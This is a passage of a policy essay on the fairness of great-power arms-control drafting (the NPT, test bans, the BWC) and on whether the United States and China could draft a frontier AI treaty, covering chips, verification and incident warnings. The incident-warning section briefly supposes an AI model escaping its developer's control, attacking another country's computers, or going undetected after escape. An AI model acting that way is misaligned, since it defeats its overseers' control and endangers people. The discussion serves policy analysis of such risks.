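Supporters of the Non-Proliferation Treaty mostly defended it by pointing to its likely consequences. The UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1576th Meeting* (1968) records Sudan's delegate making this kind of argument in May. He would have preferred limits on the nuclear powers' own weapons and a promise not to use them against countries that had none. But he said seven more countries could build a bomb fairly soon and another 36 had reactors. If the Assembly delayed, he warned, "we may have nothing at all".

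The drafting powers had a weaker claim to fair procedure, since they had consulted other governments in Geneva but kept control of the text.

### Equal states and privileged ones

The UN Charter declares its members sovereign equals, and a treaty that a few of them write for the rest seems to contradict this. In May 1968 the sponsors of the General Assembly resolution on the Non-Proliferation Treaty added a paragraph on respecting the sovereign equality of all states. Two weeks later the Assembly adopted the resolution, commending a treaty that sets different obligations for nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states.

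Drafting by a few states conflicts less with the legal equality of states than it seems to, because legal equality means that no state has authority over another, not that all have the same influence. The American international lawyer Thomas Franck notes in *Fairness in International Law and Institutions* that a state may agree by treaty to surrender some of its sovereign rights.

International law also has formal ranks. In *Great powers and outlaw states*, Gerry Simpson (2004) traces how a legal order built on sovereign equality has accommodated the great powers since the early nineteenth century. He calls the arrangement "legalised hegemony". By his definition, repeated in *Great Powers and Outlaw States Redux* (2012), lesser states recognise the superior status of a powerful elite as a political fact, and that status brings special constitutional rights and duties. Members of the elite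 treat one another roughly as equals. The permanent members' veto in the Security Council is the obvious example of legalised hegemony.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty fits this definition closely because it gives five states a privileged status. The Biological Weapons Convention fits it less well because the same two powers dominated the drafting but gave themselves no right to keep the weapons.

In a later essay, Simpson considers when to restrain hegemony, because it threatens the rule of law, and when to promote it for a more important political end. His definition can show that smaller states accepted a hierarchy, but not that they were right to accept it.

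### Why perceived fairness matters

Great powers have a practical reason to care whether other states think a rule is fair. In *Legitimacy in the International System* (1988), Franck called it surprising that nations ever obey international law, since so little force backs it. In a later book, he argues that states obey a rule more readily when they believe it came from "right process", which he calls legitimacy. He treats legitimacy as one half of fairness and distributive justice, a fair sharing of benefits and burdens, as the other.

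Franck thinks a clear rule is harder to evade. In the 1980s Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, partly over the mining of its harbours. The United States had reserved the right to keep any matter it judged domestic out of the court. Its lawyers never used that right, and Franck suggests they could hardly have told the judges that an attack on foreign harbours was a domestic matter.

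By this standard, the Non-Proliferation Treaty's clear ban on building a bomb does much better than its unclear duty to negotiate on disarmament. A nuclear-weapon state can enlarge its arsenal and still say that it is willing to negotiate.

Franck also expects a legitimate rule to treat like cases alike. Exceptions are acceptable if they follow a general principle and serve the rule's purpose, as trade preferences for the poorest countries do. Cancelling the debts of countries whose names begin with A to M would not qualify.

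The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's cut-off date of 1 January 1967 is not entirely arbitrary. A treaty meant to stop the number of nuclear-armed states from growing had to draw a line somewhere, and whether a state had already exploded a bomb was relevant. But this reasoning supports exempting five states temporarily, as a step toward disarmament, much better than it supports giving them a permanent privilege.

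Perceived fairness cannot fully explain why states obey treaties. Many governments have called the Non-Proliferation Treaty unfair for decades but have complied with it anyway, presumably because it makes them safer or because the consequences of breaking it would be too severe.

### India's objection, in public and in private

On 28 September 1967, India's delegate, V. C. Trivedi, argued against the draft Non-Proliferation Treaty in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament (*Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting*, 1967). He said that the superpowers and their allies had negotiated among themselves for about a year, while the non-aligned members had only just seen the full text. He also said there was no balance between "a platitude on the one hand and a prohibition on the other", and he wanted the nuclear powers to stop making weapons too.

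Other delegates called this demand unrealistic. Trivedi replied that it was equally unrealistic to expect countries under nuclear threat to welcome a treaty that made them less secure.

According to Kumar (2020), in *NPT@50*, Indian delegates called the offer to sell them peaceful nuclear explosions while forbidding them to develop their own "atomic apartheid". Explaining its position at the United Nations in 1968, India called the disarmament article an "imperfect obligation with no sanction behind it".

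Secret Indian papers from that April are more candid. Husain (1968), in *Note from Ambassador M.A. Husain, 'NPT and Security Assurances'*, listed India's four public objections and assessed them for his government:

| Public objection | Husain's private view |
|---|---|
| The treaty lets the nuclear powers go on building weapons | "Purely tactical", and not very convincing |
| It has no purposeful link with disarmament | A real weakness, and pressure for early steps was justified |
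| It hampers peaceful uses of nuclear energy | India's distinction between peaceful and military explosions was "scientifically untenable" |
| Only non-nuclear states must accept inspection | Best mentioned lightly, since pressing it would mainly embarrass Moscow |

Husain also advised against dwelling on China's bomb. If China looked like India's main reason for refusing, the nuclear powers might remove that reason by offering better security assurances. Talk of the threat might also strengthen the Indians who wanted their own bomb.

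Haksar (1968), the prime minister's secretary, seems to have taken the principle more seriously. In *Instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty*, he argued that the treaty would add another division to a world already split by ideology, alliances and wealth. He compared it to the peace treaty with Japan, which India had declined to sign because it was unequal. He saw staying out as a protest against the arms race.

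But Haksar began by saying that India should judge the treaty by its own interests. He also thought it "safe to predict" that any improvements on disarmament would not go far enough, and he told the delegation to vote for them and then explain that they were inadequate.

Kumar concludes that idealism served as a cover for the national interest. India's record supports him. It joined the other five treaties that the great powers drafted, but it has stayed out of the comprehensive test ban, which had many more authors and forbids every party to test, and the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which gives no group of states special rights. In *India's EoVs delivered at the 79th UNGA First Committee* (2024), the Permanent Mission of India to the UN says that India abstained on a UN resolution in November 2024 because the resolution referred to these two treaties and the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

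India has also called the comprehensive test ban discriminatory. Scroll.in reports that India's past condition for joining was an end to discrimination in favour of the five recognised nuclear powers over the elimination of nuclear weapons. This complaint is about which states have nuclear weapons, so a fairer drafting process would not have resolved it.

India's refusals therefore depended more on whether a treaty limited its own nuclear programme than on how the treaty was written. Its argument could still be right, because a government can make a sound point for selfish reasons. Sweden, which joined the treaty, raised some of the same objections.

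### Does consent given under pressure count?

Defenders of the method reply that no state has to join, which is nearly a complete answer in law. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes a treaty void if a state accepted it because of an unlawful threat or use of force. At the conference that wrote the convention, nineteen mostly Asian and African states wanted the article to cover economic and political pressure as well. Western governments feared that this would give states an excuse to escape almost any treaty, and the nineteen settled for a separate declaration condemning such pressure.

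South Korea's ratification of the Non-Proliferation Treaty was valid, even though Canada had made ratifying a condition of selling the country a reactor. Franck describes consent as historically necessary, but not always sufficient, for a rule to be legitimate. Pressure makes a government's consent weaker evidence that it thought the bargain was fair.

Freedom to refuse also depends on a country's size. India stayed out of the NPT and lost nuclear trade for decades, which significantly slowed its nuclear power programme (Weiss, *India and the NPT*). A small country that relied on one protector could not have taken that risk so easily. Still, most governments joined without much pressure, so this objection applies to a fairly small group of states, though that group included some of the countries that mattered most.

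### What the great powers can say for themselves

An arms control treaty achieves little unless the states with the weapons accept it. The 2017 nuclear ban treaty has not removed any warheads, because none of its members has nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers' consent was therefore essential, unlike Sudan's.

Great powers have a claim to refuse terms they cannot accept, but that does not entitle them to write the terms for everyone else. The United States and Russia, for example, negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention alongside dozens of other states and then joined it. The better argument for letting two powers draft first is the practical one that a conference in which every state drafted might have insisted on disarmament terms that both powers would have rejected.

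A stronger defence of letting a few states write the rules is that other states gained security. A government that decides not to build a nuclear bomb cannot make its neighbours do the same. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered countries a promise from their neighbours not to build one, checked by inspectors, in return for giving up weapons that most of them could not have built. But the benefit was uneven, because the treaty did nothing about the Chinese arsenal that India feared.

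Good results excuse an unfair procedure only if a fairer one would have failed or taken dangerously long. That seems plausible for the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. The excuse is weaker for the Biological Weapons Convention, because the United States and the Soviet Union left out an investigation procedure that several other states wanted.

### Three different complaints

Critics often run together unequal drafting, unequal obligations and unkept promises. The treaties differ on all three.

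| Treaty | Unequal drafting | Unequal obligations | Unkept promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Yes | Not on testing, but three founders can veto amendments | An end to all tests, which a later treaty requires but which is not yet in force |
| Outer Space Treaty | Yes, with changes by others | No | None of comparable weight |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Yes, with changes by others | Yes | Nuclear disarmament |
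| Biological Weapons Convention | Yes, with changes by others | No | None on chemical weapons, since a ban opened in 1993 |

Drafting by a few states seems to cause little lasting resentment by itself. Governments quarrel over inspections and export controls under the Biological Weapons Convention, but they rarely call it illegitimate because two superpowers wrote most of it. They could accept a text that others had written when it banned the same thing for every state.

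Unequal obligations cause more trouble. Finland's delegate told the UN General Assembly committee in 1968 that some critics of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were protesting against the state of the world rather than the treaty. He had a point, since five countries would have had nuclear weapons with or without the treaty. But the treaty made those five a legal category that India could not join.

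The broken promises make this inequality harder to accept. Alva Myrdal of Sweden treated the issues separately in a February 1968 speech to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament. She welcomed the co-chairmen's agreement on a text and called the unequal treatment over inspections "quite unnecessary". But she worried mainly about what would come next, and asked how other states could accept a permanent duty to forgo nuclear weapons while the nuclear powers engaged in "an interminable nuclear escalation". She denied that she was demanding something in return.

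The remedies differ too. Including more states in the negotiations would address the complaint about drafting but leave the two classes of member in place. Disarmament by the five would end the inequality and fulfill the promise, but it would not change who wrote the treaty.

### What resentment has cost

The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons is the most visible result. States adopted it by 122 votes to 1, and more than seventy have joined. The nuclear-armed states and nearly all the allies they protect stayed away from the negotiations, so this time other governments wrote the rules.

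*A Hegemonic Nuclear Order* interprets the ban through the political theorist Robert Cox, who argued that dominant powers rely on force and also on institutions and ideas that others accept. If that is right, the ban matters mainly because many states stopped accepting that a few countries may keep nuclear weapons. The practical damage has been limited so far, since no member of the ban has left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

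Resistance to stricter inspections may matter more. Brazil's 2008 defence strategy ruled out any additions to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's restrictions until the nuclear powers had made progress on disarmament. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group wanted buyers of enrichment technology to accept the additional protocol, which allows wider inspections. Brazil and Argentina objected, and the group agreed that their joint inspection agency could satisfy the rule for the time being. Egypt refuses to accept the protocol as long as Israel remains outside the treaty.

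These governments also had other motives. Brazil wanted to protect the design of its centrifuges and was planning a nuclear-powered submarine. Indonesia brought the protocol into force in 1999 and South Africa did so in 2002, though both have also criticised the nuclear powers' record on disarmament. Resentment does not stop governments that want the protocol from accepting it, though it seems to give reluctant ones a respectable reason to refuse.

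It has also made new restrictions harder to agree on. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that suppliers stop selling enrichment and reprocessing equipment to any country that did not already have a working full-scale plant. Many non-aligned governments saw this as a second division between haves and have-nots, and in 2011 the suppliers adopted a list of conditions instead of a ban.

By then the United States had negotiated a nuclear deal with India, which Weiss thinks arguably destroyed part of the treaty's philosophical foundation. Countries that had given up the bomb partly to gain access to nuclear trade could now see India buy reactors while keeping its weapons.

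## Could the United States and China draft a frontier AI treaty together?

The United States and China could probably agree on a short treaty about AI incidents or human control of nuclear weapons. A treaty limiting how capable AI models may become looks unachievable for now. At least one of the two governments would have to give up a great deal to accept the limits that can be verified, and the promises they could make easily are very hard to check.

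| Condition | Cold War texts | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two clear leaders | The United States and the Soviet Union had nearly all the warheads | The United States leads and China is a clear second |
| A shared fear | More countries with nuclear weapons | Misuse by third parties and loss of control, but also each other's progress |
| Terms that cost the drafters little | Bans on tests and weapons they could do without | Cheap for warnings and human control, expensive for limits on training |
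| Compliance each can check | Good for tests above ground, poor for germ weapons | Fair for large data centres, poor for what happens inside them |

### Two leaders, far apart

In November 2026 the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first overall, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third. All three companies are American. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but these are some months behind the top American models.

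The gap in computing power is wider. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, including chips that China makes itself. The research group expects Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as its American rival Nvidia in 2026.

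Two unequal powers can still write a treaty together. In 1963 the United States had roughly 28,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union roughly 4,000, a ratio close to that between American and Chinese computing power today. But a few thousand warheads were enough to deter an attack, so Moscow could accept having fewer. More computing power continues to produce better models, and neither side knows how much would be enough.

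This makes numerical limits awkward. An equal cap might restrict only the United States, while a freeze would preserve the American lead. Similarly, China has consistently rejected three-way nuclear arms reduction talks with Washington and Moscow because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

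### What each government fears

The fear about AI that most resembles the Cold War fear of proliferation is that criminals or terrorists will get hold of powerful models. During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments would set up a protocol to prevent this (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He added that keeping the American lead was "of utmost importance".

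Each government also sees the other as part of the danger. Trump has repeatedly said that the country that leads in AI "wins". In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in AI development, which he said would require cooperation with China. He also wanted to keep American restrictions on chip sales to China. The Chinese foreign ministry responded by complaining about "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

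Asia Times (2026) reports that many Chinese commentators thought the Trump administration had sought AI talks because it feared China was pulling ahead. By contrast, in the 1960s neither superpower thought the other wanted a non-proliferation treaty mainly to slow it down.

### What the two governments have agreed

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement had no legal force and no provision for checking compliance.

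US and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue under Trump in September 2026 as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month Xi made a state visit to Washington, where the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The next round would take place in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

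In their separate published accounts, the White House wrote of "Super Intelligence (SI)", Trump's preferred term, while China's State Council wrote of AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The White House also said that the two sides had agreed to use its term (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Diplomats can work around a difference in vocabulary, as Harriman and Gromyko did in 1963 by adjusting a translation. But Harriman and Gromyko agreed on what a nuclear explosion was, while a treaty on frontier AI would have to define the technology it covers.

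It is also unclear, according to Berkowitz, which incidents would justify using the incident channel. In mid-November the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he described this promise in two ways, as covering "any military decisions" and as covering only major military operations. The narrower promise would change very little, since no government plans to let software start a war, but the broader one could cover every missile defence system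 that fires faster than a person can react.

The Chinese account was more general. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), it included Xi's call for the two countries to prevent AI security risks together and keep the technology under human control, but no specific safety mechanism. Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders at the same gathering that he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. He also said he and Xi had agreed guardrails were good.

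Trump, Xi and Putin also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) summarizes its commitments, none of which concern AI, as UN reform, more refined fuel, immunity from international courts and a reaffirmation that nobody should fight a nuclear war.

The next chance is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. On 5 December Trump said Xi would attend, according to РИА Новости's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Trade will probably take up much of their meeting, because they still have to settle a set of tariff cuts and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

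### How much the talks are worth

Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press before the September summit that a formal agreement "may be near impossible". She thought the leaders needed only to acknowledge that AI endangered both countries, which would give their officials room to work. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, saw "a growing need" for cooperation. Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects promising.

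In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, pointed to the new working-level and military contacts as a sign that the governments wanted something more durable than friendship between two presidents. His argument matters because Trump's assurance to Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" does not cover their successors.

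Sceptics also have plenty of evidence. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) compared the two governments' accounts of the May summit and found that Washington and Beijing meant different things by "stability". Washington had promoted deals, while Beijing had promoted a doctrine. The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting differ in much the same way.

The Cold War record offers some support for optimism. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963, five weeks before they initialled the test ban. But the test ban followed years of negotiation and a complete Western draft. Researchers outside government have published draft AI treaties, but neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly proposed one.

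China may also be reluctant to draft in a group of two, because it attacked the test ban in 1963. Its foreign ministry was asked in September whether the dialogue with Washington was a sufficient framework for governing AI, and replied that the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). That does not rule out a joint draft, since the Soviet Union also took the texts it drafted with the United States to the UN, but China would have to explain why it now approved of great powers drafting a treaty before opening it to other states.

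### Chips and copying

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The best Nvidia chip China can buy is the H200, a second-tier chip, and buying it requires a licence. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the leaders left the dispute unresolved.

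American export controls on chips would complicate a treaty. China would probably ask for relief from them in return for any limit on its models, but Washington regards them as the main protection for its lead. A treaty might also require each side to declare its chips, and an honest Chinese declaration would reveal how many had been smuggled past the controls, and perhaps how.

Washington also accuses Chinese companies of copying American models. A White House memo in the spring of 2026 described "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). In September, three American security agencies named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, The Next Web reported that month. The agencies objected to distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. China says the United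 States is trying to suppress Chinese companies and build a monopoly.

The dispute over distillation would matter even if the two governments trusted each other more. Distilling a model takes much less computing power than building the original, so a treaty that limited only large training runs would not restrict it. A competitor could still catch up with an American company that obeyed the limit by copying the company's models.

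On 16 October, China's commerce ministry also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of them involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft is milder than the American chip controls and exempts technology already public through open-source releases. But under the two countries' combined controls, their engineers might need export licences to compare safety methods in any detail.

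### Private developers and the Senate

American and Soviet negotiators wrote rules for weapons their own governments owned. But private companies build frontier AI, and according to Epoch AI, five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A treaty would bind the United States, which would have to bind the companies through its own laws.

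Governments have opened private companies to treaty inspection before. Inspectors under the Non-Proliferation Treaty visit privately owned nuclear plants, and the Chemical Weapons Convention covers commercial chemical factories. But West Germany and Japan took years to settle terms that protected their industries' secrets, and an AI company's most valuable secret is a file that an intruder could copy. China would find the legal part easier, because it already makes companies register public chatbots with a regulator. Trump has resisted stronger regulation at home, arguing that it would help China.

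Anthropic and OpenAI have both called for cooperation with China on safety, so the leading developers might support a narrow treaty. But both restrict access to their products in China and say the United States must protect its lead.

Any treaty then needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present. The Senate approved the partial test ban by 80 to 19 in 1963 but rejected the comprehensive test ban by 51 to 48 in 1999. Trump's Republicans lost control of Congress in November 2026, so he would need many Democratic votes. Charles Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, called the three-way summit in Shenzhen "a historic embarrassment".

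A president can avoid the Senate's two-thirds vote by making an executive agreement, which also binds the country under international law. But a 1961 statute requires either a treaty or an act of Congress for any agreement that limits American armaments in a militarily significant way. Richard Nixon used an act of Congress in 1972, when both houses approved an interim agreement on nuclear missiles. The statute would probably cover a limit on autonomous weapons but not a pledge to warn China about accidents.

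### What each side could check today

Large data centres are the easiest thing to find because they cover a lot of ground, draw a lot of electricity and need cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses such images, company statements and chip data to estimate that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and uses 170 megawatts of power. An intelligence agency can presumably make better estimates than a small research group working from outside.

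Counting a country's chips is much harder. Production is concentrated, with one Taiwanese company making most of the chips in American data centres, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). But chips are small and easy to move once they are sold. Epoch AI estimates that computing power equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips was smuggled into China through 2025. The difference between those figures is about sixteen times the capacity of the Huawei site.

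Trade records can help detect smuggling after it happens. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling. A treaty could require both exporters and buyers to report sales, which would expose such mismatches sooner.

Whether a country could hide a large training run depends on how large it is. California's AI safety law treats a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. Suppose that an H100 performs 10¹⁵ calculations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that in practice. The time needed is then:

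time = 10²⁶ ÷ (number of chips × 10¹⁵ × 0.4)

With 81,000 chips, this would take about 36 days. A site a tenth of the size would take about a year, use about 17 megawatts and look like thousands of ordinary data centres. A run ten times larger would occupy the whole Huawei site for a year. Outside observers could therefore rule out a secret run at the top of the range with some confidence, but not one at California's threshold. Developers can also divide a run among several sites, and better methods keep reducing the calculations needed for a given level of ability.

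Satellites cannot show what a data centre's chips are doing, because a data centre training a new model looks much like one answering customers' questions. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that even the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power unless companies have to identify their customers.

Inspectors would therefore need some access to the inside. In a 2025 report on verifying AI agreements, Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six approaches. One relies on security features built into chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. They concluded that the six could eventually give states real confidence, but engineers had yet to build or thoroughly test much of the technology. In a report the same year, Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues were more hopeful, and thought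 states could verify many agreements without speculative new hardware.

Politics may delay such monitoring more than engineering does. Most advanced chips are American designs, and in July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoor" risks in a chip made for the Chinese market. Beijing is unlikely to accept monitoring that runs on components it already suspects, so the two countries would probably have to design the devices together.

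Even with access to every data centre, inspectors could not verify some promises. A stolen model fits on a few disks. A drone that waits for human approval looks the same as one that does not, and its operators can change the software in minutes. The leaders' agreement in Shenzhen could not be verified either, so in this respect it is more like the Biological Weapons Convention than the test ban.

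### Which subjects could come first

| Subject | Cost to the drafters | Could each side check? | State of the talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings about serious AI incidents | Low | Sometimes, if the effects spread | Channel agreed in September 2026 |
| Human control of nuclear launch decisions | Low | No | Joint statement in 2024 |
| Human approval for major military operations | Low to moderate | No | Agreed in November 2026, by Bessent's account |
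| Keeping powerful models from criminals and terrorists | Moderate for the United States, high for China | Yes for published models, hardly for stolen ones | Protocol discussed in May 2026 |
| Limits on large training runs | High | Only for the largest | No public negotiation |

Human control of nuclear launch decisions is the simplest provision to write, because the two governments have already agreed on the wording. Neither could verify the other's compliance, but each has a strong reason of its own to comply, which the Soviet Union did not have for giving up its germ weapons. A leader who handed the launch decision to software would be giving up power over the country's most dangerous weapons.

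Keeping powerful models away from criminals matches the Cold War precedent best but would require China to give up more. Chinese companies have won customers around the world by publishing models that anyone can use, and a ban on publishing the most capable ones would take away that advantage without affecting closed American models. Bessent said in September that the United States needed more open models of its own, so Washington might not want a ban either.

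Exchanging methods for testing models before release would be easier. Bessent expected the dialogue to cover this, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The exchange hardly needs a treaty, though it might help the two governments agree on what counts as a dangerous model.

Incident warnings look like the best subject for a first binding text. The channel exists on paper, and a 1971 agreement between Washington and Moscow offers a model. Each government promised to tell the other immediately about an accident or unauthorised act that might set off a nuclear weapon. An AI version would have to specify which events require a warning, such as a model escaping its developer's control or attacking computers in the other country, and how quickly it must be sent.

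A government would be tempted to stay silent, because a warning would also tell its rival that a laboratory had lost control of an AI model. The Soviet Union admitted the 1986 Chernobyl accident only once radiation had set off alarms at a Swedish power station two days after the explosion. Other countries might not detect an escaped AI model that did nothing conspicuous.

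## How would other states be brought into a US–China treaty on AI?

To limit AI training, the United States and China would need a few states that make chips and chip-making equipment to join from the start, and many other states to join within a few years. The best incentive they could offer would be access to AI chips, which countries have to keep replacing. But the chip-making states don't need that offer and would probably ask for a share in running the treaty instead. A treaty on incident warnings would be easier because it would be useful even if it began with only two parties.

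### Three published proposals

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty with fifteen articles and a commentary. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that thinks superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at all mental tasks) could kill everyone. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, a hundredth of the level at which California's safety law treats a model as frontier. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

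An Executive Council would run the treaty. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it could add others. Any amendment the council adopted by consensus would take effect for every party. The commentary says amendments need substantial support from the parties, but the article requires no support outside the council. Council members would therefore have much more power than the founders of the test ban, who could veto an amendment but needed a majority of all parties to ratify it. The council would also need consensus to approve surprise inspections, so either power could block an inspection of its own sites.

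Scher and colleagues also sketch a path to wider membership, which they call a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation:

1. The two powers issue a joint declaration, start tracking chips and open talks with other interested governments.
2. They exchange confidential reports every year and warn each other of large training runs. Other countries begin voluntary reports in the same format.
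3. The two lead negotiations on binding limits and test the monitoring on each other.
4. The full agreement takes effect.

Other states would first encounter the treaty as a set of forms designed by Washington and Beijing, because the stages for making superintelligence safe and then building it come later. Other states had more say in the Non-Proliferation Treaty's inspection rules, since about fifty states helped write its model inspection agreement.

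The proposal predicts that nearly all other states would follow the two powers, and that some that hesitate would face sanctions. As a last resort, parties could sabotage or bomb the facilities of any state that seemed to be developing superintelligence, even if it had never joined. Parties can promise not to retaliate against one another for such attacks, but they cannot waive the rights of a state outside the treaty. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a state's duties under the Charter, including its duty not to use force, override its obligations under any other treaty.

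Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an international agency that would set safety standards for AI, and a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which members could sell large quantities of advanced chips only to states that met those standards. The agreement would at first need only five members, all suppliers: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield expects China to stay outside the agency, at least initially, although it could later gain access to chips by accepting the same checks. The scheme isn't a US–China treaty, but the two countries could include its rule on sales in a treaty they drafted.

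Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that the NATO members and China have signed a limit on training. He expects them to press other states to join but says little else about how those states would be brought in. He asks how the limit should end and recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it lapse.

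### Which states would matter most

Four chip-making states could each do serious damage by staying out.

| State | What its companies control |
|---|---|
| Taiwan | TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors |
| Netherlands | ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits |
| South Korea | Two of the three main makers of the fast memory that AI chips need |
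| Japan | Silicon wafers, specialist chemicals and manufacturing equipment |

AI chipmaking depends on fewer suppliers than the nuclear industry ever did. Belfield notes that each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of dual-use goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. China is building its own supply chain, but a treaty would cover it because China would be a member.

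The next states to bring in would be those that host large data centres. Epoch AI estimates that about 18 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 is outside the United States and China. The United Arab Emirates is building a campus that could eventually draw five gigawatts, Saudi Arabia has similar ambitions, and Chinese companies rent chips in Malaysia. American companies own or use many of these sites, so American law would apply to some of them without the host state's help.

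A treaty that sets a low limit on computation needs many more members than one that sets a high limit, because more countries have enough chips to exceed it. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, 1,000 of them would reach 10²⁴ calculations in 29 days. Dozens of countries probably have that many. Reaching 10²⁶ in the same time would take 100,000 chips, which far fewer countries could assemble.

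Countries with capable AI developers matter for a different reason, which is that they could catch up if the United States and China both stopped. Scher and colleagues estimate that the next closest developer would do so within a couple of years. France has Mistral, Canada has Cohere, and South Korea and the Emirates have programmes of their own, though none of them leads. A government outside the treaty could also let its companies publish their models, making them available to everyone. That would be close to arming every other country, which a state did not do by building a nuclear bomb outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

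The United States has more influence over some of these states than others. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan depend on it for their defence, as they did when it pressed them not to build nuclear weapons. France has its own nuclear deterrent and stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty for 24 years.

### When the treaty would take effect

None of the fifteen articles in the draft by Scher and colleagues is devoted to entry into force. A clause might read:

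> The duty to report incidents takes effect when the United States and China have ratified this treaty. The limits on training take effect when Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea have also ratified it.

The first sentence follows the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which needed only its three founders' ratifications to take effect because their own tests were the main problem. The second resembles a condition that Italy and West Germany tried and failed to have included in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Naming three states gives each of them a veto, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force because some of the 44 states it names haven't ratified it. But three friendly governments are easier to persuade than 44, and a training limit without the Netherlands would leave out ASML, the one company that nobody can replace.

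Delay would also do more harm than it did with nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods each year cut the number of calculations needed to train a model to a given level of ability by two-thirds. At that rate, a training limit fixed at signature would become about six times weaker in 20 months, which is how long the Non-Proliferation Treaty took to enter into force.

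### The depositary, and a place for Taiwan

Two depositaries, in Washington and Beijing, would look like the natural successor to the arrangement of 1963. It would not solve the recognition problem this time, because neither government recognises Taiwan as a state. Washington could still accept Taiwan's papers, but Beijing would call them void, as it did with Taiwan's ratification of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The UN Secretary-General would follow the General Assembly, which gives China's seat to Beijing. The drafters would do better to avoid the word "state":

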